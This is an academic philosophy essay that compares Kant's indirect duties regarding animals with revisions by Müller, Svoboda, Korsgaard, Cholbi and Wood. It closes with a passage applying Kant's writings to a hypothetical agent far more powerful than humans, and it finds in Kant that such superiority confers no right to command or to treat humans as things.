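Müller accepts that people can owe the same conduct to themselves or to someone else, but he thinks it still matters whom they owe it to. If people have duties only to human beings, then the treatment of an animal matters only because of some connection with human beings. For Kant, that connection is the treatment's effect on capacities that help people act morally, mainly sympathy and gratitude. What is good for an animal is not always good for these capacities, and Müller uses a grid to show where the two differ. The version below contains his cases, except for the tax, and omits a row for conduct that makes no difference to animals.

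| | Good for people's moral capacities | Neutral for them | Bad for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good for animals** | Acting on sympathy or gratitude | Paying a tax that funds farm inspections | Facing so much animal suffering that sympathy gives out |
| **Bad for animals** | Sacrificing a bull in gratitude; enjoying a panicking cat's "smile" | Buying meat from animals whose suffering one never sees | Cruelty and ingratitude |

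Kant can encourage treatment of animals that is good for people and discourage treatment that is bad for people, but he has nothing to say about treatment that is neither. His verdicts are therefore reasonable when the same conduct is good for both animals and people, or bad for both. Müller's objection concerns the other cases.

Billions of animals suffer and die in industrial farming every year, and Müller argues that cruelty isn't the main cause. Most of the people involved, such as customers and investors, never see the animals. A woman who buys a chicken every Friday sees no suffering that she could ignore, so buying it doesn't weaken her sympathy. Kant's rule does apply to a farmer who walks past lame birds every day, but he could avoid seeing them by installing automatic feeders and keeping the shed shut. Unless hiding suffering from oneself is wrong, this would satisfy Kant's rule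 without making the birds any better off.

Slaughterhouse workers do see animals suffer. Müller draws on Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who denies that animals have moral standing. Carruthers argues that "almost any legitimate, non-trivial motive" is enough to separate an act from a generally cruel or insensitive character. A man who stuns pigs to support his family may take no pleasure in their fear, and may regret it. He would still help an injured dog on his way home. Müller concludes that he is neither cruel nor making himself insensitive, and that Kant can object only once the man's regret starts to fade.

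Carruthers is right about what such an act shows about the worker. But the work may dull his sympathy even if his motive is respectable, just as vivisection can dull a vivisectionist's even if his aim is good. Kant's remark about butchers and juries suggests that he took this risk seriously. So Kant has reason for concern even while the worker still feels regret. Even so, the pigs' protection depends on how the worker copes, and a slaughterhouse could meet Kant's concern by rotating its staff while killing pigs in the same way.

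In one of Müller's cases, someone becomes more grateful by sacrificing a bull to the Greek gods or killing a sheep to serve to a benefactor. This is bad for the animal but good for a capacity that Kant wants people to develop. The case is weaker than the others because the host could show his gratitude just as well by serving a good cheese, so Kant doesn't have to recommend killing the sheep. But if the killing is quick and painless, Kant has no reason to prefer the cheese.

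When a cat panics and hyperventilates, its face can look like an excited human smile. Müller imagines an owner who takes his cat for a drive, mistakes its terror for delight, and shares in the delight. He plans more drives, partly because they seem a good way to develop his sympathy. According to Müller, Kant has no grounds for objecting, because the same expression in a human being would mean joy, so the owner is practising the right response for his dealings with people.

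**Compassion fatigue.** Animals would benefit if more people faced what humans do to them and acted on it. But a volunteer who watches slaughterhouse films every evening may become unable to feel sympathy for anyone, or come to despise the human race. Kant warns against misanthropy, and Müller infers that he has to tell her to look away. A nurse on a cancer ward also risks exhaustion, and Kant could advise both women to take a break. But the nurse's duties to her patients give her a reason to come back, whereas on Kant's view the volunteer has no duties to the animals. If the films keep wearing her out, he could just as well advise her to practise her sympathy on something less upsetting.

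### A duty to look

If the problem is that people don't notice animals' suffering, Kant might require them to notice it. Müller reports Denis's suggestion that people have an imperfect duty to stay informed about how their actions affect others. Müller also cites an earlier article in which Svoboda argued that people who ignore suffering they could relieve miss a chance to become more virtuous. Under such a requirement, the woman who buys chicken should find out how the birds live, and the cat's owner should learn what a frightened cat looks like.

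Müller answers that attention, like sympathy, matters to Kant only because it helps us fulfil duties to people. Someone who mistakes a friend's pain for pleasure falls short, because he has a duty to relieve the pain his friend really feels. He has no such duty to a cat, so for moral practice he only needs to respond well to what the cat seems to feel.

This answer is too quick, because practice can require accuracy even when nobody depends on the result. A trainee radiologist learns on X-rays of patients who were treated long ago. She can't help them, but she has to get the diagnosis right, or she will learn to misread the next patient's X-ray. Someone who settles for his first impression of a cat may do the same with a baby, or with a stroke patient who can't speak. Kant can therefore ask owners to look carefully at their animals.

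Kant can also object to deliberate ignorance. A farmer who shuts the shed because he can't bear to see the birds has noticed his own sympathy and arranged not to act on it. If he does this often enough, he weakens the connection between feeling sympathy and wanting to help.

But just as a radiologist doesn't have to study every X-ray in the archive, people who have had enough practice are given no reason by this argument to investigate farms they have never thought about. The argument applies much better to the farmer than to his customers, most of whom have never had to avoid a feeling about the birds.

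### Svoboda's stricter version

Svoboda offers a more demanding theory, which he bases on Kant's ethics without claiming that Kant held all of it. His target is what he calls the orthodox interpretation, on which Kant's only objection to cruelty to animals is that it makes people more likely to mistreat other people. Svoboda points out that this would reduce Kant's rule to advice. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to the sufferings of others, but who helps them because it is his duty. If a cold man can do everything he owes to others, then losing one's sympathy makes duty harder without breaching any duty. Yet Kant writes that people have a *duty* to refrain from cruelty. Svoboda therefore starts from a duty to oneself:

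1. Everyone has a duty to himself to pursue moral perfection, which includes developing virtues such as benevolence.
2. So nobody may act in ways that erode his virtues or develop vices.
3. Anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to an animal or a plant does this.
4. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial, or if some reasonable and less harmful means would achieve that purpose.

It follows that nobody may knowingly cause unnecessary harm to an animal or a plant. This rule covers much more than §17. It applies to a customer who has read how the chickens live, even if she has never seen one. Svoboda thinks it would arguably require many people to become vegetarians or vegans. He also recognizes some duties to help. Caring for an injured animal is one way to develop benevolence. But people who pass up a chance to preserve a wetland are not automatically to blame, since they can become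 more virtuous in other ways.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Svoboda supports mainly by saying it is plausible and explains Kant's examples. To test it, he imagines a "principled anthropocentrist", a man who has trained himself to regard harm to animals as morally irrelevant. The man tortures kittens for amusement and is no more likely than before to harm a person. Svoboda says the man still erodes his benevolence. But if benevolence means goodwill towards people, he seems to have kept all of it. If it also includes goodwill towards kittens, we need to know why a good person must have that. The obvious answer is that kittens' suffering matters in itself, but Kant can't give that answer, at least not as a reason for a duty.

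Svoboda has a better reply, because he also includes vices in his third step. A man who enjoys torturing kittens is developing a taste for others' pain, which is a vice no matter whom he hurts. This helps with what Birch regards as the deepest problem in Kant's view. Kant makes duties regarding animals depend on what happens to erode people's empathy, so someone incapable of empathy seems to violate no duty by torturing a dog. But such a person could still become more malicious.

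The reply doesn't extend to people without malice. A man who buys the cheapest eggs when he could easily afford better ones takes no pleasure in the hens' condition. Svoboda's rule probably condemns him, since he knowingly contributes to harm that he could avoid at little cost. But it is hard to say which vice he is developing unless a benevolent person would already care about the hens. Svoboda's theory is therefore less secure when it goes further than Kant than when it forbids cruelty, which Kant also forbids.

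### Against an ordinary human interest

A duty that covers some treatment of animals may still give way to what people want. Müller thinks Kant's duties regarding animals carry little weight. He imagines a beautiful piece of land that could grow crops for a starving person. Leaving it untouched would help its owner develop his love of beauty, but that love is valuable mainly because it helps people do their duty. It would be absurd to develop it instead of doing one's duty. Müller thinks the same holds for cultivating sympathy with animals, which would have to give way to another person's livelihood, customs or even favourite food.

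Svoboda, by contrast, sees no particular risk that other duties will override the duty to avoid unnecessary harm to animals. He argues that this duty comes from a duty to oneself, which is as important as any other duty.

Both overlook some differences between conflicts. The easiest conflict to settle is between a man's own pleasure and his duty to avoid cruelty. Kant recognizes no direct duty to make oneself happy, so a man who would enjoy a dogfight has no competing duty and must not attend, however great his pleasure would be.

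Other people's happiness is a harder case, because Kant says that everyone ought to promote it. But he adds that we may refuse people things they think will make them happy if we don't agree (6:388). Suppose a diner asks a cook to skin an eel alive because he believes it tastes better that way. The cook can refuse without failing in any duty to the diner, whose dinner would be only slightly worse. Müller's argument doesn't apply here, because skinning the eel could damage the cook's sympathy, not just deprive him of a chance to cultivate it.

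When a person's life is at stake, the duty regarding animals looks much weaker. Kant told his students that vivisectionists could justify their cruelty by a good aim, and he would hardly let a child starve to spare a father the experience of killing a rabbit badly. Most of the conflicts that people argue about fall between the cases of the eel and the rabbit. For example, a farmer may be unable to make a living without crowding his pigs. His poverty is serious, but so is the prospect that he will spend thirty years learning to ignore the pigs' suffering, and Kant gives no method for deciding such conflicts.

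Kant's limits restrict most ordinary human interests even less than this. If a family wants cheap bacon but nobody in the family has seen the pigs or thought about them, then on Kant's account they have no duty regarding the pigs that could conflict with their wish.

### Whether people can care for animals in the way Kant asks

Kant asks people to do more than refrain from cruelty to animals. According to a later set of lecture notes (27:710), he said that people demean themselves if they torment animals or "otherwise treat them without love". Yet he also says that animals have only relative worth, as means. Philosophy Now's *Fellow Creatures by Christine Korsgaard* quotes Korsgaard as calling this outlook "inherently unstable, if not absolutely incoherent".

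Chapter 6 of her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) develops this charge. In *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) separates Kant's claim that people's duties regarding animals are duties to themselves from his reason for thinking they have such duties. As she understands it, his reason is that cruelty, indifference and ingratitude to animals promote the same faults towards people. She finds this incoherent because, if animals are enough like human beings for people to be cruel to them, whatever is wrong with cruelty to human beings should also be wrong with cruelty to animals.

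Kant can reasonably answer this part of the charge. A boy damages his sympathy whether he gets used to a dog's pain or torments his sister, but tormenting his sister also wrongs a person. Tzachi Zamir, another critic, asks why cruelty to animals should damage anyone's humanity if animals don't matter morally. Müller replies that Kant never claims it does. Cruelty damages sympathy, which is only a tool that helps people act morally, and a person can damage a tool without wronging anyone else.

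The harder part of the charge, as Birch reports it, is Korsgaard's doubt that anyone can sincerely love an animal, or be grateful to it, while believing that it can't make any moral claim on them. Sebo (2019) describes a related argument from Korsgaard's book that people who treat animals well for their own sake, and not for the animals' sake, are still treating the animals as means, so their characters won't improve.

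Svoboda's reply to a similar objection is the best answer to the argument that Sebo describes. Benevolence requires real concern for someone else's well-being, so a person who looks after a dog while thinking only about his own virtue will not become benevolent. Svoboda compares him to someone who sets out to be a good friend but ignores what his friend needs. People often take something up for one reason and act for another once they have started. In the same way, Kant can say that an owner has a duty to himself to become someone who cares about his dog, and that he then acts out of concern for the dog.

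The owner still believes that the dog has only relative worth. Birch suggests that Kant could settle for "quasi-love" and "quasi-gratitude", which have the feelings of love and gratitude without the judgement that the animal is valuable for its own sake. He thinks this would make Kant consistent but show how ugly the view is.

A more attractive reply builds on a footnote in Korsgaard's own 2004 lecture, *Fellow Creatures*. She observes that Kant's theory of value has room for things that people value for their own sakes although they are not ends in themselves. A woman may love an old pear tree that no longer bears fruit, and want it to flourish, without believing that it has a claim on anyone. The tree's worth is relative, because it depends on her caring, but she doesn't value it as a means to anything. Kant praises a similar attitude, the love of crystals and plants apart from any intention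 to use them. To allow that animals can be valued in this way, he would have to give up his statement that they have worth only *as means*, but he could keep the claim that they are not ends in themselves.

Korsgaard objects that this kind of value could not support a general duty to animals, because it depends on somebody happening to care. This is a good objection to a duty *to* animals, but it is less damaging to a duty to oneself, because Kant requires people to preserve the feelings that make them care.

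Whether this defense of Kant works depends on what sympathy is. In another footnote to the lecture, Korsgaard says that on Kant's view sympathy is something like a taste for helping, which happens to coincide with duty. She prefers Aristotle's view that a person who feels sympathy may be perceiving a reason to help. If sympathy is a taste, an owner can maintain it because it is useful, as someone might maintain a liking for long walks because they are good for his heart. He needn't believe that his dog's pain gives him any reason to act, apart from his duty to himself.

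If Korsgaard is right, Kant's view puts a dog owner in a strange position. When his dog whimpers, the pain itself seems to him a reason to help. Kant tells him to preserve this impression because it will help him treat people well, but also tells him that it is false in the dog's case.

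## Kantians who withdraw the permissions

Korsgaard, Michael Cholbi, Allen Wood and Nico Müller have each tried to keep most of Kant's ethics while holding that people owe something to animals themselves. If Korsgaard is right about sympathy, for example, a whimpering dog gives its owner a real reason to help. The four philosophers give different grounds for what we owe animals, so they differ in how many of Kant's permissions they keep. Korsgaard and Müller withdraw most of them, while Cholbi ends up close to Kant.

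### What people claim for themselves when they choose

Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, starts from biology. A plant turns towards the sun without feeling anything, but an animal that perceives its surroundings also finds them pleasant or frightening, so things can be good or bad from its own point of view. Korsgaard calls what is good in this sense the natural good. It doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to act, since reasons arise only when rational beings make choices.

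The woman who saves up for cello lessons treats what is good for her as something that everyone has reason to respect. Korsgaard agrees with Kant that only a rational being can make such a claim, but she asks what the woman is claiming value for. Suppose the woman also turns down a well-paid job testing a painful drug. She can't be refusing out of respect for her own choice, because she hasn't made one yet. She refuses because the pain would be bad for her, and she expects other people to accept that as a reason. But pain is bad for her as an animal, just as it is bad for a hare. The argument has four steps:

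1. A rational being can pursue something only if it takes it to be good, in a sense that gives everyone reasons.
2. Before it chooses, all it has to go on is that some things are good or bad for it.
3. So in choosing, it claims that its own good counts for everyone, simply because it is a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
4. Other animals are such creatures too, so it has to accept that their good counts as well.

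Korsgaard concedes that animals can't help make moral laws, but she points out that a law can protect those who had no part in making it. In an example she borrows from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a country's law against murder also protects foreign visitors, and people owe it to the visitors not to kill them. On her view, Kant saw that only rational beings can claim to be ends in themselves, but wrongly inferred that the claim covers only them.

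### Can or must

Birch thinks the argument fails at the third step. He grants that people *can*, and often do, value themselves as sentient creatures, but Korsgaard needs to show that they *must* do so to act rationally. Her examples of things that are good for us as animals are food, sex, comfort, and freedom from pain and fear. Birch points out that most of these also keep us able to reason, since nobody thinks well when starving or terrified. A strict Kantian could therefore value them for that purpose alone. Sex for pleasure is harder to explain this way, but a rational being doesn't have to think it good, and Kant didn't.

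Some choices do not fit the strict Kantian's explanation. A dying woman may ask for morphine although she knows it will cloud her mind. She takes relief from pain to be good even when it impairs her reason. Birch could answer that she does not have to take it to be good, since someone more austere would refuse the morphine. That is true, so Korsgaard has not shown that every rational being must accept her conclusion, and Kant wanted moral laws to bind every rational being. But very few people are so austere. Anyone who has asked a dentist for an injection just because drilling hurts has made the claim that Korsgaard's argument needs.

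The austere view also has troubling implications for humans. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) argues that if rationality is an end in itself and our animal nature is not, then humans too have only indirect moral status in much of what they do. A strict Kantian can say that a doctor who gives a dying woman morphine is respecting her choice, but a baby with colic has chosen nothing, and it would be odd to relieve its pain only to protect its future reasoning.

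(Birch has a second doubt, about the first step. He thinks he could regard eating a cake as bad and eat it anyway, without being any less rational.)

### Korsgaard's verdicts

Kant's usual test for whether someone uses a person merely as a means is whether the person could agree to it. Animals can't agree to anything in this sense. Korsgaard's example is a cat that people both trick and force by luring it into a baited cage for its own benefit. She still thinks people may deal with animals, rather than leave them alone, in ways that the animals would plausibly consent to if they could. This means that the arrangement has to be fair, benefit both sides and let the animal live something like its own kind of life.

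**Killing.** Korsgaard forbids even the quick and painless slaughter that Kant allowed, because no hen would plausibly consent to die early to be eaten. She also rejects the common excuse that animals have less to lose. In a passage from *Fellow Creatures* quoted in The New York Review of Books, she writes that a rabbit's life "contains absolutely everything of value" for the rabbit. This is also why one animal can't replace another. Peter Singer once suggested that if his family's dog, Max, died painlessly, they could breed another dog to have good experiences in his place. Korsgaard answers that Max's experiences were good because they were good *for Max*, and another dog's pleasure does nothing for him. The same answer applies to a farmer who kills one hen and buys another just like it.

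Birch sees a tension in Korsgaard's view. In *Fellow Creatures*, she allows owners to neuter their pets because the owners can provide "effective substitutes" for what the animals lose. Birch asks why, if people may take away an animal's chance to breed as long as it lives well otherwise, a farmer may not cut short its life on the same condition. Korsgaard could reply that killing an animal, unlike neutering it, leaves it unable to enjoy any substitute. A farmer might say that his hens exist only because he means to sell them. Kant rejected that argument when it was applied to a king's subjects, and anyone who thinks hens are ends in themselves has to reject it for hens too.

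**Work.** Korsgaard allows people to keep companion animals and to use guide dogs, guard dogs, and police and rescue animals, provided the animals have proper living conditions. She is more hesitant about wool, milk and eggs. According to Birch, she does not object to owning animals as such, because owning a being is wrong if it could run its own life, and animals are not autonomous in that way.

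Her test is much more demanding than Kant's. He asked whether the work was within the animal's strength, whereas she asks whether the whole arrangement is good for the animal. The cart horse in the narrow stall passes his test but not hers. Wilson's dairy cow might pass her test while the farmer is milking the cow, but would fail it when he sends the cow to slaughter for giving less milk.

**Experiments.** Korsgaard's ban on painful, invasive or fatal medical research applies however good the purpose, so it would have ruled out even Banting and Best's work. In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, her best point against people who think the benefits justify the harm is that the same calculation would sometimes justify fatal experiments on humans. Singer accepts this, but most people want to protect humans from such calculations while still applying them to animals,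 which Korsgaard calls inconsistent. She also doubts that anyone can do the calculation. Researchers have been learning from animals' bodies since Roman times, so nobody knows how many animals have suffered for a given cure. She is also unsure that one creature's pain and another's add up to something worse, since no creature feels both.

Korsgaard is less convincing when she questions whether animal research saves lives. Leonard Thompson, the first diabetic to receive insulin, was treated at fourteen and died at 27. She thinks it is more accurate to say that research extends lives, and she doubts that this is a reason to "cut moral corners". But thirteen years is a long time for a boy who might otherwise have died within weeks. Her case depends on the claim that nobody may sacrifice one creature's good for another's, and if that claim is right, it doesn't matter whether we say research saves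 lives or extends them.

The prohibition may have exceptions in emergencies. The New York Review of Books reports that Korsgaard considers whether people may put their own species first when lives are at stake, as when rats are spreading plague. Those rats are themselves a danger to people, whereas a laboratory dog poses no danger to the patients its death might help.

### Whether Korsgaard's duties are owed to animals

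In *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, Müller (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that Korsgaard's reasoning works, and asks whether it establishes duties to animals. Korsgaard holds that someone can owe a duty to another being either in the sense that the being has the authority to impose it or in the sense that the duty protects the being. She thinks people owe duties to each other in both senses, but to animals only in the second. Müller objects that a duty that protects a being without coming from its authority is exactly what Kant calls a duty *with regard to* that being. The only authority behind Korsgaard's duties to animals is the agent's own, so he thinks they are additional duties to oneself under a different name.

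Korsgaard agrees with Kant that our duties to animals "arise by way of our duties to ourselves", but they disagree about more than wording. Kant holds that a man may not beat his dog because doing so damages the man's sympathy, while Korsgaard's reason is that the beating is bad for the dog. Her rule would therefore apply even to a man whose sympathy no beating could damage, and to a woman who buys a chicken every Friday but has never seen one alive.

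Müller's second objection is that duties regarding animals may weigh less than duties to people, although Korsgaard wants animals to matter as much as people do. On his reading, a person who ignores an animal's good is only being inconsistent about what she has already claimed for herself. He compares this person to someone who plants vegetables and so commits herself to tending them. If a neighbour needs help, the gardener should leave the garden, because consistency in her own projects matters less than what she owes to others. If duties regarding animals are like this, they would usually give way to duties to people, and many of the experiments that Korsgaard forbids might be permissible.

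The comparison is unfair to Korsgaard. Suppose a landlord thinks that cold matters when he feels it but not when his tenants do. Leaving them without heating is wrong mainly because they are cold, and his inconsistency shows that he has overlooked this reason. Korsgaard can say the same about animals. But Müller is right that she needs a further argument to show that the two kinds of duty weigh the same, since she bases them on different things.

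Onora O'Neill would question whether it matters so much to whom people owe a duty. In *Kant on duties regarding nonrational nature* (1998), a pair of papers by her and Wood, she defends duties that people do not owe to the beings they concern. *Kant e a natureza não racional* (2023), a Brazilian article, compares her defence with Korsgaard's theory and describes the advantages of O'Neill's approach for environmental as well as animal ethics. O'Neill begins with what agents ought to do, not with who has a claim on them. Her approach makes it possible to ask directly whether people may poison a remote lake, which is hard to object to if one first asks who has a claim, because a lake can't have one. Korsgaard, by contrast, thinks that species and ecosystems matter only because they matter to individual creatures.

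O'Neill has a good reply to anyone who thinks a duty must be weak or unreal unless someone can claim it. If she is right, Korsgaard also loses little by accepting Müller's first objection. But O'Neill's approach doesn't by itself tell us what the duties are. A ban on needless injury might leave farming as it is or end it, depending on what people need, and we can't tell which without deciding how much an animal's own good counts. Most people also think that a man who tortures a dog wrongs the dog, but not that a man who pollutes a lake wrongs the lake, and O'Neill's account leaves out this difference.

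### Animal welfare as a good that people can trade

Cholbi thinks Kant classified goods wrongly. Kant held that only a good will is good without conditions, and that courage, wealth and even happiness are good only in combination with a good will. Courage, for example, makes a robber worse. Cholbi argues that animal welfare fits neither category. A cheetah that hunts well and defends its territory is flourishing, and this is good whether or not any rational being has a good will. Nor can the cheetah misuse its welfare as a robber misuses courage. Cholbi concludes that animal welfare is a final good, worth pursuing for its own sake, and that people have a direct duty to promote it.

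Cholbi admits that he has no positive argument for the last step. He can only say that moral agents must respond appropriately to what is good, even when its goodness does not depend on them. Kant would have found this unsatisfactory, since he wanted to derive duties from reason. Cholbi thinks Kantians lose less than they suppose by giving up this requirement.

The duty is imperfect, like the duty to help other people, so nobody has to rescue every mistreated animal. Cholbi also gives animal welfare a price in Kant's sense, not dignity, so people may trade one animal's welfare for the greater welfare of others. They may sterilize animals, keep predator numbers down, or capture members of an endangered species to study them. No one may do such things to human beings for the general good. A hiker may shoot a hungry bear that is attacking a child if only a bullet will stop it, because the child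 has dignity and the bear's welfare does not. This also answers Korsgaard's charge of inconsistency. Weighing up animals' interests but not people's is consistent if the two really have different kinds of value.

Cholbi's verdicts are close to Kant's. He rejects painful slaughter and miserable conditions on farms, but he doesn't require vegetarianism. He rules out making animals suffer merely to entertain people, and painful experiments where painless alternatives exist. If no alternative exists and the benefit is large, his theory leaves open whether the experiment is permissible, so he could allow the insulin research. He improves greatly on Kant because he can count the harm to the animals themselves. Months of severe pain for thousands of monkeys is a strong reason against research to shorten the common cold, however that research affects the researchers.

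If welfare is tradable, a cosmetics company could justify tormenting rabbits by paying for a sanctuary that does rabbits more good overall. Cholbi says that animal welfare limits how people may pursue their ends, which suggests that he would object, but he also denies that we owe animals any perfect duties, which are what normally rule out such trades. A second problem is that animals might be replaceable. Cholbi insists that a duty to one animal remains a duty to that animal even if another's greater need overrides it. This works when a vet can treat only one of two animals that need help. It works less well when an owner kills a hen and breeds another, because on his theory the new hen's welfare seems to make up for the loss.

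### Respect for parts of a rational nature

Wood stays closer to Kant's claim that rational nature is what deserves respect, but he proposes that people should respect it even where it is incomplete. Cholbi summarizes him as saying that animals have moral status because they possess part of the "infrastructure" of rational nature. For example, a dog can want things, remember where it buried a bone and try another way round a fence. Humans couldn't reason about what to do without abilities like these. On this view, it is inconsistent to hold reason in high regard while treating the abilities that make it possible with contempt.

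Wood's view accounts for human babies better than Kant's does. Kant has to appeal to the kind of being a baby is, whereas Wood can point to something the baby already has. Müller notes that Wood thinks rational nature has value before anyone makes a choice, so people can only detect that value, while Korsgaard thinks people create value by choosing. Wood therefore doesn't need the step that Birch attacks.

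But it is hard to say which preconditions of reasoning deserve respect. Oxygen is one, and we owe it none. Even if we count only mental abilities, the theory seems to give an odd reason for sparing a dog pain. Pain can make reasoning harder or even impossible, but it is bad for the dog because of how it feels.

Wood's principle rules out wanton cruelty without any appeal to the cruel person's character. Its implications for Kant's permissions are less clear. A butcher who kills a pig painlessly destroys every ability it had, which looks like a failure of respect. But if a pig has only part of what deserves respect, perhaps a good enough purpose justifies killing it, though the principle doesn't specify how good the purpose has to be.

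### Happiness as an end that includes animals

Müller makes the most radical change. He gives up the idea that a duty to someone requires that person's will to constrain the agent's. He thinks each person is bound only by the moral law he gives himself, so it doesn't matter that a horse can't bind its rider, because another human being can't either. On his account, a duty is *to* others if it follows from the end of promoting their happiness, and to oneself if it follows from the end of one's own moral perfection. Kant says in the *Doctrine of Virtue* that everyone must adopt both ends. Müller takes happiness to be a matter of feeling good, so the others whose happiness counts include animals that can feel good or bad.

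People promote a friend's happiness mainly by helping with what the friend is trying to do. Müller thinks they should promote an animal's happiness in the same way, guided by its own behaviour. He adds a duty not to exalt oneself, which forbids a person to think he deserves happiness more than a pig does, because deserving happiness depends on how one responds to the moral law, and the pig isn't subject to it.

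Müller uses this theory to object to the use of animals as such. Earlier critics, he says, mostly object to its effects or conditions. Regan argues that using animals violates their right not to be harmed, and the lawyer Gary Francione that it treats them as property. A farmer can answer both by promising to use animals more gently, or under better laws. Müller wants to explain what would still be wrong. He describes a farmer who may pet his pigs and call the vet when they are ill, but who looks after them only as far as this is compatible with what he wants from them. Müller calls this putting a self-interested limit on benevolence, and thinks it is a vice because duty should limit the pursuit of one's own happiness, not the other way round. On this view, feeding a pig to fatten it for slaughter is not a kindness, even if the pig enjoys every meal.

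This doesn't condemn everything people gain from animals. A gardener may put a passing horse's droppings on his roses. A sanctuary may charge visitors to see its animals if that is the best way to pay for their care. A guide dog is a harder case, since its owner benefits from its work. If he would retire the dog as soon as the work made it unhappy, he doesn't put his own interest first and seems free of the vice.

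One could object that people limit their benevolence to each other all the time. Someone who spends Saturday fishing could have visited lonely neighbours instead, and Kant doesn't call him vicious. Kant says that the duty to promote others' happiness has no definite limits, and that its extent depends partly on a person's own true needs (6:393). Müller allows people only the minimum of happiness they need to remain moral agents, and he accepts that his theory tends towards self-sacrifice. His argument would be more plausible if it relied on the farmer's power over the pigs. The neighbours still run their own lives while the angler fishes, but the farmer decides where a pig lives, what it eats and when it dies, all to suit himself.

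People who use animals may also have other people's happiness in mind. A farmer has a family to feed, and a researcher may hope to cure the sick. Müller replies that if such people really face a conflict of duties, they should regret what they do to the animals, look for another way and try not to end up in the same position again. They also need a reason for deciding against the animals, and it can't be that humans deserve more. If they meet these demands, his argument may excuse them. Few farms or laboratories would meet them, but Banting and Best might have. They had no obvious alternative, and they could have justified their experiments by the number of people with diabetes, without claiming that any of those people deserved more than a dog. On medical research, Müller's argument is less strict than Korsgaard's prohibition, although he changes Kant's theory more than she does.

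### A cow struck by lightning

Korsgaard objects to eating meat because animals are killed for it. Müller thinks this leaves a gap, which he illustrates with an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond. If lightning kills a cow, eating it does the cow no harm, but many vegetarians would still refuse. Shoppers can make a similar excuse. A supermarket orders tinned meat by the box or pallet, and its supplier orders it by the truckload, so one customer's purchase hardly ever changes how many animals die. Arguments about harm can even favour eating some meat. Harvesting crops kills animals, so a person who ate deer killed on the road might cause fewer deaths than a vegan.

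Müller's solution is a duty to oneself that people have only because they also have duties to animals. Kant's account of lying has the same structure, since a liar makes himself contemptible in his own eyes only because lying also wrongs others. Müller likewise thinks people should treat a death as a serious event if they had duties to the one who died. Anyone who regards the body as just another ingredient weakens his own sense that others matter. This applies to the cow struck by lightning and to the woman with her Friday chicken, who has never had any suffering to ignore.

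The argument fits ordinary meat eating well, because shoppers treat a chicken breast much as they treat a loaf of bread. It is weaker as an argument against ever eating animals. Medical students cut up human bodies for practical purposes, and many schools hold a ceremony to thank the donors, so people can evidently use a body and still take the death seriously. A family that had cared for an old cow for years might mourn her, eat her and waste nothing. Müller would need to show that this too turns the cow into a mere resource, and whether it does may depend on what eating a body means in a particular culture.

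### The verdicts compared

Entries in italics are what a theory seems to imply where the philosopher gives no explicit verdict.

| | Painless killing for food | Work | Painful experiments with a good aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kant** | Authorized | Authorized within the animal's strength, with gratitude afterwards | Accepted in the lectures |
| **Korsgaard** | Forbidden | Allowed if it is fair, benefits the animal and suits its kind of life | Forbidden |
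| **Cholbi** | Allowed if the animal also lived decently | *Allowed if the animal does not suffer for trivial ends* | Forbidden if a painless alternative exists; *otherwise open* |
| **Wood** | *Unclear; depends on how good the purpose must be* | *Allowed if it shows no contempt for the animal's abilities* | *Unclear, for the same reason as killing* |
| **Müller** | Forbidden if done for the user's own ends; ordinary meat eating is also wrong | Forbidden if the user's interests limit his care for the animal | *Usually forbidden, but open in a real conflict of duties* |

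## What the same rules would mean for humans facing a stronger agent

The philosophers in this debate all ask what humans may do to weaker creatures. One can also imagine an agent as far above humans in power and intelligence as humans are above sheep. Would it be right to class humans as things? If it did so anyway, what would Kant's rules about animals allow it to do to them? Kant comes close to answering the first question. He never considered how an agent that classed humans as things ought to treat them, so any answer to the second is an inference from what he wrote about animals.

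### Rational beings on other planets

Kant took the idea of superior beings seriously. In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), thirty years before the *Groundwork*, he speculated that inhabitants of planets farther from the sun are made of finer matter and so think faster and more clearly. He placed humans somewhere in the middle and suggested that beings on the outer planets might marvel at Newton as we would at an ape.

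In his later ethics, being cleverer gives nobody a higher rank. He writes in the *Groundwork* that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings and not just for humans (4:389). When he tells people to treat "humanity" as an end, he means to include any being with a capacity for reason, such as an angel or a rational alien, as Sebo (2005) notes in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*. *Kant's Treatment of Animals* also takes the word to mean "rational nature as such". A visitor from Saturn would therefore be a person, and so would every human it met. (Until they meet it in experience, humans have no duties to it.)

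Kant deals with a superior being most directly in a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Citizens are equal, he says, when nobody can put another under a legal obligation without accepting a law that lets the other do the same to him. He then imagines the most sublime being he can think of apart from God, "a great Aeon, for instance", a kind of spirit in ancient Gnostic religion. If he and the Aeon each do their duty in their own positions, he sees no reason why he should only have to obey while the Aeon has a right to command (8:350). God is an exception because he is the only being to whom the concept of duty does not apply. But even God's laws, Kant adds, bind a person only if that person could have agreed to them.

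However great the Aeon is, it has no right to command on that basis, because it still has duties and so is subject to the same moral law as a human. But it could have some kinds of authority. In the same footnote, Kant accepts that a magistrate outranks other citizens while he holds office, since the rank belongs to the post and he gives it up when he resigns. Humans could presumably appoint an Aeon on those terms.

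In the *Introduction to the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant lists four kinds of being with whom humans might have a legal relation (6:241). Animals have neither rights nor duties, other humans have both, slaves would have only duties, and God would have only rights. Kant finds a real legal relation only between beings who have both. An agent that gave humans orders and recognized no obligations to them would be claiming God's status and treating humans as slaves, and Kant finds no real legal relation in either case. The agent could not class humans with animals either, because Kant reserves that category for beings without reason.

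Kant makes an exception to this scheme in *The Science of Right*, where he allows a court to make a criminal another person's property. The owner may sell the criminal and use his powers for anything that isn't shameful, but has no right over his life or limbs. The exception is ugly, but it depends on the criminal's own act and a court's judgement, not on the owner's superiority, and Kant says the criminal's children do not inherit his condition.

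### Subjects, livestock and tools

A much stronger agent might one day borrow the argument of Kant's king. The king thinks he may lead his subjects to war because, like farm animals, they exist in such numbers only thanks to him. The agent might even have better evidence than the king, if most people alive depended on food it grew and medicines it made. Kant denies that such facts make the subjects anyone's property, though he doesn't dispute the facts themselves. He likewise says that a slave's owner cannot claim the slave's child in return for the cost of raising it, because somebody had a duty to raise the child anyway.

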